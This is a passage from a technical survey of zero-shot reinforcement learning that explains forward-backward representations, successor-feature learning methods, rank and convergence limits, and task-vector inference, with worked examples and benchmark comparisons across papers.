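All policies share one B, which makes the compression harder. The best patterns for a policy that walks forward may differ from those for one that jumps, and in general no single B gives the best approximation for both.

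### Why long-run visits are easier to compress

This compression would work much less well on the one-step transition matrix P. In the loop, P moves each state to the next one, so its three singular values are all 1. The patterns are therefore equally large, and there is no good choice of which to drop. Adding up the discounted visits makes one pattern larger than the others.

Touati and colleagues argue that the problem arises in physical systems generally. A robot moves very little between two control steps, so P is close to the identity matrix, whose singular values are all 1. Over longer periods, small differences between starting points matter less. Two neighbouring positions in a room lead to much the same places a hundred steps later, so their rows in the visit table are similar and a few patterns can describe both.

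Touati and colleagues give the example of a random walk on a ring, where the agent moves left or right with equal probability. With 100 states and γ = 0.99, the 11 largest patterns account for 22% of the sum of squared entries in the one-step matrix P, compared with 98% in the visit table. They suggest that this may be why FB performed better in their tests than successor features based on a low-rank model of P.

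## Choosing features before the tasks are known

Unlike FB, universal successor features need base features from another source. Features that describe the state well are a natural choice when the later tasks are unknown, but they can be nearly useless for specifying tasks.

### Describing a state and specifying a task

When a point moves around a square room, its position (x, y) describes the state completely. But if x and y are the base features, the reward can only have the form ax + by, as in the *Ms. Pacman* example, so no point away from the walls can be the best location.

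Suppose (0, 0) is the centre of the room, the data covers the room evenly, and the agent uses regression to fit a reward for reaching a goal. The fitted reward rises from the centre towards the goal and keeps rising beyond it. If the goal is halfway to the east wall, the agent goes all the way to the wall. If the goal is the centre, both weights are zero and the agent has no reason to go anywhere.

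(x, y) is a good representation by the usual standards, which assume that the agent feeds the representation into another network. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) ask for a compact representation that contains enough information for a good policy, ignores irrelevant detail and places states with similar values close together. A network can then compute nonlinear functions of that representation, such as the distance to a goal, but base features only enter a weighted sum, which can't.

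Touati and colleagues show how much the choice matters with a ring of n states, where the agent can step left or right. Two features, instead of one per state, are enough to reach any state:

φ(s) = (cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n))

For a goal g, the agent sets z = φ(g). The reward in state s is then φ(s)·φ(g) = cos(2π(s − g)/n), which is highest at g and falls off on both sides, so the best policy takes the shorter way round to g. If the ring is a clock face and the goal is 3, the reward is 1 at 3, 0.87 at 2 and 4, 0 at 12 and 6, and −1 at 9. A grid that wraps around at the edges needs one sine and one cosine per axis, so four features are enough for all 10,000 goals in a 100 × 100 grid.

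These features fit the actual reward badly. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere on the clock, the best fit peaks at 1/6 and accounts for only a sixth of the squared reward. The policy is still exactly right, because the fitted reward ranks the actions correctly.

### Laplacian features

The sine and cosine are examples of Laplacian features. The Laplacian of a policy takes a function f of the state and subtracts from f(s) the average of f over the next states. For some functions, called eigenfunctions, the result is f multiplied by a constant. For a random walk on the clock, this constant is about 0.13 for the sine and cosine, and 2 for a function that alternates between 1 and −1. Laplacian features are the eigenfunctions with the smallest constants, which change most slowly along the agent's path.

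A network can learn Laplacian features by minimizing the average of ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² over recorded transitions, together with the independence penalty. The first term gives consecutive states similar features, and the penalty prevents all states from getting the same features. As with the rows of the visit table, two squares on either side of a long wall can have very different features. In an open room, the first Laplacian features resemble the x and y coordinates. Later ones rise and fall several times, and a weighted sum of these can peak inside the room.

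### The first systematic comparison

In 2023, Touati and colleagues compared FB with successor features based on ten feature learners. One was a fixed random network. Four learned features by reconstructing the state, inferring the action taken between two states, predicting the next state, or predicting the next state's features. Another was APS, which rewards diverse behaviour. The other four used the structure of the transitions: Laplacian features, a low-rank model of single steps, and two approximations of the long-run state visits of the policy that collected the data.

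The 13 tasks came from four simulated environments. One task was to reach 20 goals in a maze. The other 12 were split equally among a two-legged walker, a "cheetah" and a four-legged robot, and included walking, running and jumping. The researchers repeated almost every combination on three datasets, each collected by a different exploration algorithm, with ten random seeds per dataset. They scored each agent as a percentage of what TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, achieved when trained on the same data with the task's reward.

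FB averaged 81% and Laplacian features 74%. No other method performed consistently well. Learning features by inferring actions or by predicting the next state worked for the walker and the cheetah but failed in the maze. Touati and colleagues think this is because the maze's state was already (x, y), so these methods had nothing to add. The low-rank model of single steps did well in the maze but not for the walker or the cheetah. Many methods worked on the four-legged robot, even random features, so results on that robot do little to distinguish good features from bad ones.

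All environments were deterministic. On one dataset, TD3 itself did poorly on all four-legged tasks, so the percentages for those tasks are hard to interpret.

### The best features near a reference policy

The comparison does not explain why FB and Laplacian features did best. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derives the features that give the highest expected return on random tasks. The paper considers three families of tasks:

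- independent random rewards in every state (white noise)
- a reward at one random goal
- rewards of random size and sign at several random places

To make the problem solvable, Ollivier assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy π₀, such as the one that collected the data. The agent pays a penalty for deviating from π₀, and a parameter T sets its size. When T is large, the best policy is π₀ with a slight shift towards better actions:

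π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/T)

where Q is the Q-function of π₀ for the task. The agent therefore needs the successor features of only one policy. It fits the reward by regression, and the resulting estimate Q̂ takes the place of Q. Compared with following π₀, its gain is proportional to

‖Q‖² − ‖Q̂ − Q‖²

where the norm ‖·‖ measures only differences between actions in the same state. An error that raises the values of all actions in a state equally costs nothing. The best features turn out to be the reward functions for which the choice of action matters most, relative to the size of the reward.

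All three families lead to the same features. In the first two, the average product of the rewards in two different places is zero, and the expected gain depends on the rewards only through such average products. The third family adds a term for the average reward, but this doesn't change the features because a constant reward does not affect the choice of action.

For a deterministic environment and γ close to 1, the optimal features are the eigenfunctions of M₀ + M₀* with the largest eigenvalues, where M₀ is the visit table of the reference policy and M₀* is its time-reversed version. Laplacian features come from a similar sum for single steps, so they combine the two directions of time before long-run effects are included, while the optimal features combine them afterwards. FB compresses M₀ without combining the two directions.

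Laplacian and optimal features agree if π₀ makes every transition as often as its reverse, as in a random walk on the ring. This condition fails whenever speed is part of the state; a car driving forward cannot return to its previous position and speed in one step. In the extreme case of a one-way loop with a single action in each state, the Laplacian still ranks slow waves above fast ones. Under Ollivier's criterion all features score zero, which is correct because the agent has no choices to make.

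The best features also depend on the discount factor γ. They describe large-scale differences in reward when γ is close to 1, and fine local differences when γ is close to 0 and the agent only has to compare the immediate rewards of its actions.

Ollivier also rules out the obvious method of learning features by sampling random tasks and minimizing the average squared error in the Bellman equation. When the tasks are white-noise rewards or random goals, this error depends only on the number of features. With 100 state-action pairs and 10 independent features, it is 90 however good the features are.

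The theory suggests that FB and Laplacian features did well because, of the methods in the 2023 comparison, they come closest to the optimum. But zero-shot agents usually take the highest-valued action, which can be far from what the reference policy would do. Ollivier notes that how far the approximation extends in practice is unclear. The paper also gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features.

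### Distances as features

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, chose features φ so that the distance ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ is the smallest number of steps from state s to state g. They learned these features by treating −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ as the value of s in a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches g. They trained this value by temporal-difference learning, with a loss that favours the fastest routes in the data.

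The agent then learns policies for moving in every direction z through the feature space, with the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z. To reach g, it sets z to the direction from φ(s) to φ(g) and updates it in each new state. This avoids the problem with slopes. In an open room, the distances between (x, y) coordinates are already right, and an agent that kept correcting its direction could reach any point. But for other rewards, the agent still fits a single z by regression and keeps it fixed.

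Exact features of this kind often don't exist. On a ring of four states, neighbours are one step apart and opposite states are two steps apart. Both states in one opposite pair would have to lie exactly halfway between the other two, which would put them at the same point even though they are two steps apart. One-way transitions are another problem, because the distance between φ(s) and φ(g) is the same in both directions, while dropping off a ledge may take one step and climbing back may take ten. The proof that moving straight towards φ(g) is optimal requires distances accurate to within a quarter of a step.

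Approximate distances were still useful. In four tests with a four-legged robot in large mazes, the agent scored between 21 and 49 out of 100, while FB, Laplacian features and two other feature choices scored 0 in all four. Its scores rose to between 51 and 65 when it aimed for recorded states partway to the goal. Choosing these states adds some planning at test time, but it only requires comparing stored features.

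### A basis for every policy

*Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that, under every policy, the discounted visits to a state equal the visits from starting there plus the discounted visits from entering it. This relation is linear, so every possible set of visits has the form Φw + b, where Φ and b depend on the environment but not on the policy. A policy then corresponds to a vector of coordinates w.

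In an example with two rooms, the agent can stay or switch rooms at each step. Let γ = 0.5, let the agent start in room 1, and scale the visits so that they add up to 1. If w₁ and w₂ are the shares of steps in which the agent stays in room 1 and room 2, the other two shares follow:

- switching from room 1: (1 − w₁ − 0.5w₂)/1.5
- switching from room 2: (0.5 − 0.5w₁ − w₂)/1.5

No share can be negative, so the possible values of (w₁, w₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The agent always switches rooms at the first corner, always stays in room 1 at the second, and moves to room 2 and stays there at the third. A reward assigns a value to each share, and the best policy is at one of the corners.

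For a fixed start, the number of coordinates an exact basis needs is the number of state-action pairs minus the number of states, which is 90,000 for 10,000 states and 10 actions. The practical method therefore learns a compressed basis. During this stage it predicts the visits of policies chosen by random codes, not policies that are greedy for a task vector. FB's features depend on greedy policies, which Agarwal and colleagues consider prone to overestimation and unstable training.

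### Predicting features instead of states

*Regularized latent dynamics prediction* (RLDP) combines next-state feature prediction with the independence penalty. It is simpler because its features do not depend on any policy. The network encodes a state and uses the next few recorded actions to predict the features of the states that followed. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* argues that this avoids a weakness of methods that learn features from visits, which have to predict what happens after actions that the data may not contain.

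Without the penalty, the features of different states became more alike during training, even though a slowly changing copy of the network supplied the targets. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to stop this. In the 2023 comparison, a similar learner without the penalty was not among the methods that did well in the maze or on the walker and cheetah.

Besides preventing collapse, the penalty probably also makes most of the features nonlinear functions of the state, which (x, y) lacks. A point moving in a plane has two position coordinates and two velocities, so for 512 features to vary independently, most of them must be nonlinear functions of these four numbers.

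When every method used 512 features, RLDP averaged 586 out of 1,000 over 16 tasks, compared with 580 for proto successor measures, 576 for FB and 170 for random features. Its simple objective therefore worked about as well as the complicated ones. RLDP also had the highest average on five of six datasets from partly trained or mixed policies, though its lead over Hilbert features was statistically significant on only three.

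A test on a simulated humanoid suggests that learning features in advance can reduce performance. An agent that learned its features and policies together scored 218 on one rotation task, while the best agent with fixed features scored 14. The first agent also trained for longer, which may have contributed to the gap.

*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) also predicts features, but over the long run and for each policy π_z. Its state encoder prepares the input for the policy, and its task encoder supplies the base features. For a robot in a building, the state encoder might represent joint positions and speeds, and the task encoder the layout of the rooms. A predictor estimates the successor features from the encoded state, an action and z. The loss is the usual one for universal successor features, except that the error also trains the state encoder. A second predictor swaps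 the roles of the two encoders and trains the task encoder.

In an idealized version where the predictors are always fully trained, the features keep their initial spread, so they cannot collapse. Bagatella and colleagues also prove that training moves the encoders towards a low-rank approximation of the visit tables, as in FB. Their main proof assumes that every transition is as likely as its reverse, which again excludes systems whose state includes velocity.

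The tests covered 65 tasks, with input from either body sensors or images. In the table, movement scores are out of 1,000 and goal scores are success rates in percent.

| Features | Movement, sensors | Movement, images | Goals, sensors | Goals, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 591 | 293 | 15 | 31 |
| Hilbert | 620 | 391 | 38 | 33 |
| FB | 648 | 456 | 39 | 40 |
| RLDP | 610 | 526 | 27 | 39 |
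| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 | 38 | 41 |

TD-JEPA has a large lead only in movement from images. With sensor input, FB is about as good.

### Where reimplementations disagree

The same methods can score very differently when another group trains them. The RLDP paper also reports a comparison in which each method used its own best number of features. The next table compares its averages (2026) with those of Bagatella and colleagues (2025) for the same four simulated bodies with sensor input.

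| Features | Walker, 2026 | Walker, 2025 | All four bodies, 2026 | All four bodies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 137 | 770 | 389 | 591 |
| Hilbert | 348 | 796 | 285 | 620 |
| FB | 595 | 812 | 544 | 648 |
| Proto successor measures | 689 | not tested | 612 | not tested |
| RLDP | 621 | 724 | 629 | 610 |

In the 2026 results, RLDP scores far higher than Laplacian and Hilbert features. In the 2025 results, the three are within 30 points of one another, with Hilbert features slightly ahead. Bagatella and colleagues tuned every method over comparable settings and gave each one an explicit state encoder, which on average improved the older methods too. The 2023 comparison also found that Laplacian features worked well on the walker. The score of 137 therefore probably reflects the training setup more than the features.

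Even within one paper, results can depend heavily on settings. In the RLDP paper, FB scored 977 on the walker's flip task when it used 512 features, but 206 when it used the number recommended by earlier work.

The results for narrow datasets also conflict. RLDP did best on the mixed-quality data in its own paper, but on the goal-reaching data, which also has low coverage, its success rate with sensor input was 27%, against 39% for FB. FB scored 0 in all four of Park and colleagues' maze tests but reached 37% to 73% with sensor input in the ant mazes that Bagatella and colleagues used. The two studies used different mazes and data, and Bagatella and colleagues also trained the policies to stay close to the recorded actions, so the zeros do not show that FB's features are unsuitable for mazes.

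## How many rewards one representation can serve, and whether training converges

FB's guarantee of an optimal policy for every reward assumes an exact factorization, but trained networks only approximate one. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach work out how large an exact representation must be and ask whether training would find it.

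### The size of an exact representation

The paper counts visits to state-action pairs instead of states, with the starting pair as the first visit. A policy's visit table is then, up to a constant factor, the square matrix (I − γPπ)⁻¹, with one row and one column per pair. This matrix is invertible, so its rank equals the number of pairs. The product of F and B has rank at most d, so it can match the table only if d is at least the number of pairs.

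An environment with 10,000 states and 10 actions would need d = 100,000 dimensions, one per state-action pair, to represent every reward function exactly. Experiments typically use between 50 and 512. In a continuous space, no finite d is enough.

The exact number of dimensions depends on what the visit table counts. If rewards depend only on the state, 10,000 are enough, because B can be the one-hot code of the state and F can hold the corresponding row of visit densities. But this compresses nothing, since F is then as large as the visit table.

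This result is about exact values for every possible reward, but good policies for a narrower set of tasks can need far fewer dimensions. On the clock face, two features were enough to reach any goal by the shorter route, even though they fit the reward poorly.

### Rewards that the task vector misses

If d is smaller than the table requires, there is always a nonzero reward for which the task vector z = E[r(x)B(x)] is zero. FB then predicts a value of zero for every action.

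In the three-state loop, the rank-one approximation had B = 1 in every state. A reward of 7 in state 2 and −7 in state 3 therefore gives z = 0. The correct values for states 1, 2 and 3 are 4, −6 and 2, but FB predicts 0 for all of them. The errors grow in proportion to the rewards, which is how Zheng and colleagues prove that the errors can be arbitrarily large.

The result is compatible with Touati and Ollivier's earlier error bound, although it was presented as a problem for that bound. The bound is proportional to the largest reward, so it also grows by a factor of 1,000. Scaling up a reward also doesn't change which policy is best. The more serious problem is that z = 0 gives the agent no information about the task. All actions look equally good, so it may choose the worst one.

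Touati and colleagues already noted in 2023 that an exact solution in a continuous space needs infinitely many dimensions, and that with finite d the policies are optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of B's entries (the span of B). They added that a designer can make d as large as desired without supplying any other input. The newer paper adds the minimum size for finite environments and a way to construct rewards that FB misses.

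Neither paper shows how much performance is lost on useful tasks. FB tends to drop the smallest patterns in the visit table, so it should have the most trouble with rewards that vary sharply between neighbouring states. Reaching an exact spot depends on this kind of fine detail, as does a task that alternates between rewards and penalties from one square to the next, though few people would set the latter.

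Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a larger dimension d improves performance. Zheng and colleagues varied d between 25 and 512 in their variant of FB, and performance changed a lot but did not consistently improve as d grew. But ordinary FB had done far better on the walker's flip task with 512 features than with the number recommended by earlier work.

### Why the usual convergence proof fails

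Even if d is large enough, training still has to find the right F and B. The standard proof that a Bellman update converges relies on the update being a γ-contraction, which means it shrinks the distance between any two sets of predictions to at most γ times what it was. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one solution and that repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. The update for the visit table of a fixed policy is a γ-contraction, so in the loop, where γ = 0.5, each full update at least halves the largest error.

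FB's update does not have this property, because its policies change along with its predictions. The proof uses a rotation. Suppose F is (1, 0) for going left and (0, 1) for going right, and z = (1, 0). Then F·z is 1 for left and 0 for right, so the agent goes left. If F and B both rotate clockwise by 90 degrees, every product F·B stays the same. But F is now (0, −1) for left and (1, 0) for right, so with the same z the agent goes right.

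The two versions predict the same visits, so the distance between them is zero. But their policies differ, so their predictions can differ after the next update. The update is therefore not a contraction, because a contraction can't turn a distance of zero into a positive one.

This does not prove that FB fails to converge, as Zheng and colleagues note. The standard convergence proof relies on a contraction, which has only one solution, but rotating F, B and z together turns any exact FB solution into others that are equally good. That proof therefore could not apply even if training always reached one of these solutions.

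An update can still be a contraction when the policy depends on the predictions. In ordinary Q-learning, the greedy policy changes with the Q-values, yet the exact update is a contraction. The same is true of the values ψ·z in universal successor features, as long as the base features are fixed. FB, however, also changes B during training, which changes the reward that each z represents. Whether FB converges to an exact solution is an open problem.

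### A test with three states

To see what happens in practice, the researchers trained FB in an environment with three states and three actions. In the first state, one action keeps the agent there, and the other two lead to separate absorbing states, which the agent never leaves. They set d = 9, the number of state-action pairs, so that a lack of dimensions could not cause errors. They also computed the visit densities exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

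After 100,000 training steps, the mean squared error of the densities was still about 0.04. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned and optimal policies was about 0.01, where the divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. One-step FB, the simplified method the paper proposes, brought all its errors below 10⁻⁷ within 40,000 steps.

However, One-step FB only had to fit a single table for a fixed policy, which the paper describes as supervised learning, whereas FB had to fit a different table for every z while the policies behind those tables kept changing. The experiment also did not measure how much reward the agents lost, which may be very little at a divergence of 0.01.

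The paper therefore emphasizes a test that applies to both methods. Doubling a reward should double all predicted values, and adding a constant to the reward should raise them all by the same amount. The error on this test was 10⁻⁴ for FB and 5 × 10⁻⁹ for one-step FB, which is 20,000 times smaller.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to FB. The researchers replaced FB's greedy policies with softmax policies, which choose better actions more often than worse ones. Doubling the reward makes a softmax policy choose the best actions even more often, which changes the states it visits, so even an exact FB solution could have some error on this test. One-step FB passes the doubling part of the test automatically because its F does not depend on z. The density error is better evidence because the researchers computed the correct densities for the same softmax policies.

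FB's errors also persisted with other learning rates, softmax temperatures and network designs, and in a second environment with five states. This suggests FB has a training problem, at least with the networks and optimizer in these tests.

### Improving once on the data-collecting policy

In one-step FB, unlike ordinary FB, F does not take z as an input, and the next action a′ in the loss comes from the data instead of from π_z. F and B therefore describe only the policy that collected the data. For a new reward, the agent computes z as in ordinary FB, and F·z is that policy's Q-function. Choosing actions with a high F·z then amounts to one step of policy improvement.

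This no longer guarantees an optimal policy, and the result depends heavily on the data. In the variant of the loop where the reward of 7 lay behind a side exit, one improvement on the old policy did not find the reward because that policy never went from state 4 to state 5. If the data instead comes from an agent that chooses at random in states 1 and 4, taking the exit has a value of about 1.94 and continuing round the loop has a value of about 0.13, so a single improvement finds the best policy.

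Random data can also mislead the agent. A short path along a cliff looks bad if the data-collecting policy often falls off the edge, even though a careful agent could follow it safely.

### Results in ten domains

Zheng and colleagues compared the two versions on 46 tasks in ten domains. The first four domains in the table use data from an exploration algorithm. Their scores are returns, with a maximum of 250 for the robot arm and 1,000 for the other three. The remaining scores are success rates in percent. The last column gives the best score among four other methods in the main comparison: Laplacian features, Hilbert features, and the feature learners ICVF and BYOL-γ.

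| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 (ICVF) |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 (ICVF) |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 (ICVF) |
| Robot arm, reaching | 10 | 22 | 23 (ICVF) |
| Large ant maze | 25 | 30 | 34 (Hilbert) |
| Ant maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 (ICVF) |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 (Hilbert) |
| Arranging a scene | 6 | 8 | 19 (Hilbert) |
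| Moving a cube, images | 12 | 14 | 11 (BYOL-γ) |
| Arranging a scene, images | 13 | 16 | 4 (Hilbert) |

One-step FB beats FB in eight domains, most clearly on the quadruped. It does worse in the maze with teleporters and on the walker, though the difference on the walker is smaller than the variation between training runs. The paper reports that one-step FB is the best method or within 5% of the best in six domains, but the table supports only five.

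The paper also gives two figures for the average gain over FB, 24% and 1.4 times. The 1.4 figure matches the plain average of the ten ratios, 1.43. The paper does not define the 24% figure, which doesn't match the median gain of 28% either.

The average depends heavily on a few domains. Without the quadruped and the robot arm, it falls to 1.18. The cube task counts as a 50% gain because its success rate rose from 2% to 3%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

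FB was also a weak baseline here, scoring 400 on the walker compared with 812 in the tests of TD-JEPA, so its low scores may partly reflect the training setup. Besides better convergence, the gains could also come from the fact that one-step FB takes a′ from the data, so it never estimates the values of actions that the data does not contain.

### Features that depend on the task

Other researchers have tried to make FB more expressive. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, let the later features depend on what the earlier ones reveal about the task. They split z and B into blocks and compute

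z₁ = E[r(x)B₁(x)]

z₂ = E[r(x)B₂(x, z₁)]

and so on. If z₁ shows that the reward is in the top left of a maze, B₂ can describe that corner in detail.

Suppose a building has four rooms with four squares each. Eight fixed features can't exactly represent a reward at each of the 16 squares. But with two blocks of four features, the first block can identify the room and the second the square within that room. This works for one goal at a time. With goals in two rooms, the second block can't describe both rooms with the same precision.

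The optimality theorem still holds when B depends on z, provided that z = E[r(x)B(x, z)]. This equation would normally be hard to solve because z appears on both sides, but here the agent can compute z one block at a time, since each block depends only on the earlier ones. Cetin and colleagues also prove that two blocks are enough to represent any relation between rewards and task vectors, including nonlinear ones.

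But this does not remove the rank limit. For any single z, the product of F and B still has rank at most d, while the visit table of that policy has full rank. The patterns can now differ between policies, though, which helps most when γ is close to 1, because a policy's visits then depend mainly on where it spends its time in the long run, and this varies by policy.

The experiments used four or eight blocks and produced moderate gains, which were largest on tasks that required spatial precision or behaviour unlike that in the data. For example, performance rose by 15% when a robot arm had to reach goals. Adapting policy training to fixed datasets often made a much larger difference. Cetin and colleagues conclude that expressivity was not a key limiting factor in the environments they tested. This is the most direct evidence that the rank limit does little harm to performance on common benchmarks,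 but it is weak evidence about tasks that need more precision than those benchmarks do.

### Goals that are not sums of rewards

Even an exact FB representation covers only goals that are sums of rewards. Soft FB, the variant with a bonus for randomness, extends the method to goals defined by any differentiable function of the discounted visits, such as spreading visits evenly over all states or matching the visits in a demonstration.

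The bonus makes each policy choose actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q, where Q includes expected future bonuses. In the environment with one state and two actions, equal rewards give a 50:50 split. If the first action's reward is higher by about 1.39, the policy chooses it about 80% of the time, because e^1.39 is about 4. With suitable rewards, this method can produce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

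Bagatella and colleagues use this to prove that, if the factorization is exact for every z, then for any such goal some task vector comes arbitrarily close to the best result. The theorem does not give a method for finding this vector. In practice, the agent searches over candidate vectors, using F and B to estimate the visits each would produce. This needs no further training, but it takes more computation than a single average over rewards.

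In simple continuous environments, soft FB solved several tasks that ordinary FB could not. But it still uses average visits, so the agent that flips a coin and collects either an apple or a berry would appear to collect half of each, unless the state records what it has already picked up.

### Switching policies at a subgoal

A long task may require an agent to follow one policy and then another. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, show how to compute the value of such a plan from ordinary visit tables. Suppose the agent follows policy 1 until it reaches a subgoal g, and policy 2 from then on. The value of this plan from state s is

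V₁(s) + D × (V₂(g) − V₁(g))

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of following only one of the policies. D is the average discount when the agent first reaches g. It equals policy 1's discounted visits to g from s, divided by its discounted visits to g from g itself, with the starting state included in both counts. The division removes the effect of later returns to g.

On the fruit map with equal weights, the GPI agent went straight to the berry because neither stored policy collected both fruits from S. The agent could instead follow policy 1 to the apple at A and then switch to policy 2. Policy 1 is worth 0.9 from S and nothing more after A. Policy 2 is worth 0.9 from A, which the agent reaches after two steps, so D = 0.81. This plan is worth 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.9 = 1.629, the value of the best route.

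Stojanovic and Proutiere use the formula to train a high-level policy that chooses subgoals, and train a second policy to reach them. Earlier methods often placed subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead, which works badly if some directions are much slower than others. The formula instead computes each subgoal's value as though the agent will switch when it reaches that subgoal, however long that takes. It also includes rewards collected on the way, so it works for tasks other than reaching a goal. The trained agent picks a subgoal again at every step.

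The formula requires no learning beyond the visit tables, but the practical method must still train both policies before the agent receives a task. In the experiments, the method outperformed agents without subgoals, both at reaching goals and on tasks with more general rewards. At reaching goals, it matched the best existing methods that use subgoals.

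## Turning a task description into a task vector

A pretrained zero-shot agent takes a task vector as input, so a user has to turn every request into one. This usually requires only an average or a small regression. However, the resulting vector can describe a very different task from the one the user intended, even if the agent's policies are good.

### Rewards, goals and demonstrations

The usual starting point is a set of stored states with a reward for each. With universal successor features, the agent fits these rewards by regression on the base features:

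z = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ(s)r(s)]

With FB, the task vector is z = E[r(s)B(s)]. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 labelled states per task in most of their tests, and some later studies used 50,000.

If the user has an explicit reward function, such as a formula for a robot's forward speed, a computer can label the stored states. Touati and colleagues call the method truly zero-shot only in this case, and few-shot if the rewards come as samples. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) points out that the stored states may be unavailable because the training data is proprietary. Labelling can also take a lot of work when the agent sees only images, because success is hard to judge from a single picture.

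Specifying a goal takes much less information than regression on rewards, because the agent needs only one example of the goal state g and sets z = B(g). *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 50 target poses for a simulated humanoid. The agent reached the pose in 50% of attempts with z = B(g), but in only 14% when z came from regression on a reward for closeness to the pose.

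A demonstration is a sequence of states to imitate, without rewards. The agent can score each state by how much more common it is in the demonstration than in the stored data. If ρ_E and ρ are the two distributions, the reward is ρ_E(s)/ρ(s), and the FB formula becomes

z = E_ρ[ (ρ_E(s)/ρ(s)) B(s) ] = E_{ρ_E}[ B(s) ]

The ratio cancels, so the agent only has to average B over the demonstrated states. *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also tested the logarithm of the ratio as the reward. The logarithm has a stronger theoretical justification but requires training a classifier for every demonstration, and the two versions performed almost identically.

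The average ignores the order of the states. On the clock face with sine and cosine features, a demonstration that moves back and forth between 2 and 4 gives a vector pointing to 3. One that circles the whole clock averages to zero, so the agent has nothing to imitate.

### Language prompts

*RLZero* turns a sentence into a demonstration, then turns the demonstration into a task vector z. First, a video generator produces a short clip of the agent's body doing what the sentence describes. The generator learns from uncaptioned recordings of the agent, and a separate encoder, already trained on internet videos, links these recordings to language. Next, an image-matching model replaces each generated frame with the most similar recorded one. It compares short runs of frames because a single image does not show speed. Each recorded frame comes with the agent's state, read from the body's sensors.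 Finally, the agent averages the features of these states to get z.

Sikchi and colleagues tested 25 prompts, such as "do lunges" and "walk using three legs", on four simulated bodies, with five runs per prompt. A multimodal language model compared the results with those of a baseline policy. *RLZero* beat the baseline in 104 of 125 comparisons (83.2%), and GenRL, an earlier system that trains a new policy for every prompt, did so in 96 (76.8%). This difference is too small to show that either performs better, but *RLZero* was much faster, needing about 25 seconds per prompt while GenRL needed three to five hours.

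The system can also skip generating a video and imitate an existing one, even if it shows a different body. A simulated humanoid, for example, copied a clip of a cat doing a handstand. Other attempts failed because the generator could not produce a suitable clip, as with "kick" for the two-legged walker. The image matching also sometimes relied on the background or mixed up the walker's head and legs, which look alike. A user can spot both kinds of error by checking the frames before the agent moves.

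### What regression leaves out

If the requested reward is not a weighted sum of the features, regression replaces it with the closest weighted sum, which is the reward's projection onto the span of the features. The task vector contains no information about the rest of the reward.

Suppose the data contains three states, x = −1, 0 and 1, equally often, and the only feature is x. The average of x² is 2/3. For a reward of 1 at x = 1 and 0 elsewhere, the average of x·r is 1/3, so z = (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5. The table shows this task and two others.

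| Reward at −1, 0, 1 | z | Fitted reward at −1, 0, 1 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | Goes to x = 1, as intended |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | No goal at all |
| 0, 1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05, 0, 0.05 | Walks past the larger reward to x = 1 |

In the last task, a reward of 0.1 determines the behaviour and a reward of 1 has no effect. The agent's behaviour depends only on the direction of z, not its magnitude, so it is the same in the first and third tasks.

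Adding x² as a second feature would not help, because x² is also zero at x = 0. If we also add a constant feature, the regression can represent the second task exactly, as 1 − x². A constant never affects which action is best, but without it the regression would not find the right weight for x² here.

The fit also depends on which states are common in the data. Suppose the reward is 1 at x = 1 and 0.8 at x = −1. With equal sampling, z = (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1, and the agent correctly goes right. If the data contains x = −1 twice as often as x = 1, then for the same reward z = (1 − 2 × 0.8)/3 = −0.2, and the agent goes left.

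### Beyond least squares

A reward that fits badly can still produce the right policy, as the clock face showed. Tu and colleagues express this in a bound. Let r̂ be the fitted reward, and suppose the agent follows the best policy for r̂. Its loss on the true reward r is at most

‖M_r̂ − M_r‖₁ × max |r̂ − r|

where M_r̂ and M_r are the discounted state visits of the best policies for the two rewards. The loss is zero if either factor is zero. Regression works only on the second one. Since each policy's visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), the first factor is at most 2/(1 − γ), which gives the same price for a wrong reward as in the bound for GPI.

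The agent can't compute the first factor, because it doesn't know which states the best policy would visit. Tu and colleagues instead try to preserve the ranking of the states, arguing that rewards with similar rankings usually lead to similar behaviour. They note that this is an empirical observation, not a theorem. Even identical rankings can call for different behaviour. With γ = 0.9, an agent should give up a steady reward of 1 for a reward of 100 that is ten steps away, but not for a reward of 2 at the same distance, although both rank above 1.

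Their method, BLS, splits the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a set N with all the others. It starts from the regression solution z₀ and adjusts z to reduce

log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·z) + λ E[(φ(s)·z − φ(s)·z₀)²]

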